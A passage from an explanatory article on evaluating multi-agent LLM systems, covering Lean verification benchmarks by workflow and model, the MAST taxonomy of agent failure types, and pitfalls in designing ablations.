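- *Sequential agents* write a program and proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. Sixteen agents work separately on each problem, and one success is enough.
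- *Subgoal decomposition* starts with one program. An automatic solver proves what it can, and separate agents work on the remaining proof goals in parallel. If an agent decides that its goal can't be proved, the system changes the program and keeps whatever proofs still apply.

Counting any success among sixteen attempts is fair here, because Lean can identify the correct attempt without any hidden tests.

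| Model | Verina: sequential | Verina: subgoals | Clever-Loom: sequential | Clever-Loom: subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

Splitting the work helped Gemini slightly and hurt the other three models. Gemini was the weakest of the four with sequential agents, which resembles the invented example, but the other models' losses don't follow their strength. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost far more than GPT-5 on Clever-Loom, although it had done better on its own.

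The losses are again better established than the gains. The subgoal system could use up to 1,024 turns per problem and the sequential agents 512, so a smaller nominal budget can't explain why three models did worse with the subgoal system. Gemini's gains of 2.1 and 1.4 points are small enough that they could be due to chance or the larger budget. Gloeckle and colleagues describe the subgoal system's advantage with Gemini as significant, based on curves that compare the workflows at different amounts of computation.

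The subgoal system may still be useful on problems that are too large for one agent. With Claude 4.5 Opus, it used 357 subagents to verify Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that is difficult to prove correct, after people had divided the algorithm into three parts and written a specification for each. It also continued to benefit from extra computation for longer than a sequential agent did. With GPT-5 on Clever-Loom, starting a second copy of the subgoal system became worthwhile only after about 1,200 model calls, compared with 22 for a sequential agent.

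### Finding causes in traces

A grid shows that a workflow suits one model better than another, but not why. Reading the traces is one way to look for causes. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, systematically read traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2, a continuation of AutoGen.

Expert annotators developed MAST, a list of 14 failure types in three categories, without starting from an existing list. They read traces, noted what went wrong, and compared and grouped their notes until they found no new types in new traces. Several annotators then labelled the same small batches of traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the end they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These annotators had helped refine the definitions, so newcomers might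 agree less.

To label more traces, they gave a language model the definitions and some examples. It matched the experts on 94% of its decisions, but this figure makes it look more accurate than it is, because most failure types are absent from most runs. If a run contains two of the 14 types, an annotator that never reports a failure is still right about the other 12, or 86%. The model's kappa was 0.77, and it missed about 23% of the failures the experts had found.

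The next table gives two figures for each failure category. Cemri and colleagues report the category's share of all failures, and *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) gives the share of the 1,642 published traces with at least one failure of that kind.

| Category | Examples | Share of failures | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not knowing when to stop | 44% | 58.1% |
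| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's message, withholding information, acting against one's own reasoning | 32% | 53.3% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking too little, approving a wrong result | 24% | 55.2% |

The categories overlap. About 75% of the traces have at least one failure, and those traces have failures from 2.2 of the three categories on average. The labels don't show which failure came first or whether fixing it would have made the run succeed. The shares also depend on which traces the researchers collect. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the paper gave shares of 42%, 37% and 21%.

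On programming tasks with the same model, MetaGPT had far fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, though misalignment still appeared in 63% of MetaGPT's published traces. MetaGPT had more verification failures, perhaps because ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing.

Such rates are hard to compare when one workflow has more handoffs between agents than another. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* estimates that a handoff succeeds about 94% of the time. At that rate, a run with 12 handoffs has a $1-0.94^{12}\approx52\%$ chance of at least one failure, and a run with three has a 17% chance, even though each handoff is equally reliable.

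*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with failures that developers had reported on GitHub while building and maintaining agent systems, and found that 63% of them belonged to types with no equivalent in MAST. MAST covers coordination in more detail, so it is better suited to studying how agents work together than to finding every reason a product breaks.

### When a coordination failure comes from the model

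A label such as "inter-agent misalignment" describes where a failure appeared, but a stronger model might still have avoided it. The most common type in that category, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, accounts for 13% of all failures, and an agent working alone can make the same mistake. The three types most clearly about messages (ignoring another agent's input, withholding information and restarting the conversation) together make up only about 5% of all failures.

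Even lost or ignored messages have close equivalents in a single agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* adapts MAST to agents that work alone and treats these failures as failures to carry information from one step to the next. An agent that forgets what it read ten steps ago and an agent that ignores another agent's message may both use long contexts poorly.

Comparing a team's failures with a single agent's can therefore mislead. Kim and colleagues put coordination failures at 0% for independent teams and 12.4% for hybrid teams, but the independent agents couldn't miscommunicate because they had no way to communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) warns about the same problem in its own MAST analysis.

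Some failures involve both the workflow and the model. AgentVerse, for example, first asks the model to list a fixed number of experts in a strict format. When *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting problems caused 53% of its errors on MMLU-Pro and 57% on MATH. A stronger model might follow the format, and a developer could also make the software accept a looser one. Since either change could prevent these errors, it makes little sense to attribute them to the model or the workflow alone.

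Other failures would occur with any model. For example, ChatDev's coding agent can't implement a detailed requirement if no other agent passes it on. MetaGPT's near-zero scores on E2EDev with all six models may be another example.

Changing only the model or only the workflow and rerunning the system is a better test of what causes a failure than the category the failure is assigned to. When Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had fewer failures in the *system design* category with GPT-4o. MetaGPT's design was the same in both cases, so the model must affect how often these failures occur.

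They also modified ChatDev while keeping GPT-4o as the base model. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 points, and checking the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. If the set has 32 tasks, which would fit both figures, these gains are three and five more successes. Even five changes in the same direction would then occur by chance about 6% of the time ($2\times0.5^5$). The extra check also adds model calls, so the larger gain may come partly from more computation.

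The repairs suggest that a better workflow can help even when the model stays the same. Cemri and colleagues go further and conjecture that better base models won't be enough to solve these problems. A good test would be to run the original and repaired versions of ChatDev with several generations of models and see whether the repairs help less with newer models.

### What an ablation removes

An ablation can be misleading even when the base model stays the same. Removing an agent takes away its instructions, but also its model calls, the text it adds to the conversation, and any tools only it could use, such as the browser of Magentic-One's web agent. In Kim and colleagues' grid, going from a centralized team to an independent one removes the orchestrator and also reduces the average number of turns from 27.7 to 11.4, so the change in score could come from either.

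The developers also tuned the remaining agents while the removed one was still in place. If a programmer's prompt tells it to follow the architect's list of files, removing the architect leaves an instruction that refers to nothing. MetaGPT's engineer had this disadvantage when it worked alone. An ablation like this measures how much the finished system depends on a role. That can be much more than the role would add to a system designed to work well without it.

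Removing one part at a time can also misstate how much the parts contribute together. Suppose two reviewers catch the same errors. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both lets those errors through. If a tester finds errors and a programmer fixes them, removing either one loses the whole benefit, so adding up the two losses counts it twice.

Replacing a role is a fairer ablation than deleting it. For example, researchers could use the reviewer's model calls for a second attempt by the programmer, with the same tools and a similar number of tokens. To test whether the content of the messages matters, they can substitute messages from unrelated tasks, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did with debates. They should also rewrite the remaining prompts for the smaller team and tune both versions equally on separate tasks.

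The value of a role can change with the model too, so the best ablation tests every combination of roles with each model. MetaGPT's engineer could work with or without each of three other roles, which makes eight versions of the team. Testing all eight with three models on 50 tasks would take 1,200 runs. This would cost about $1,700 at $1.39 per run, the cost of the full team in MetaGPT's own ablation.
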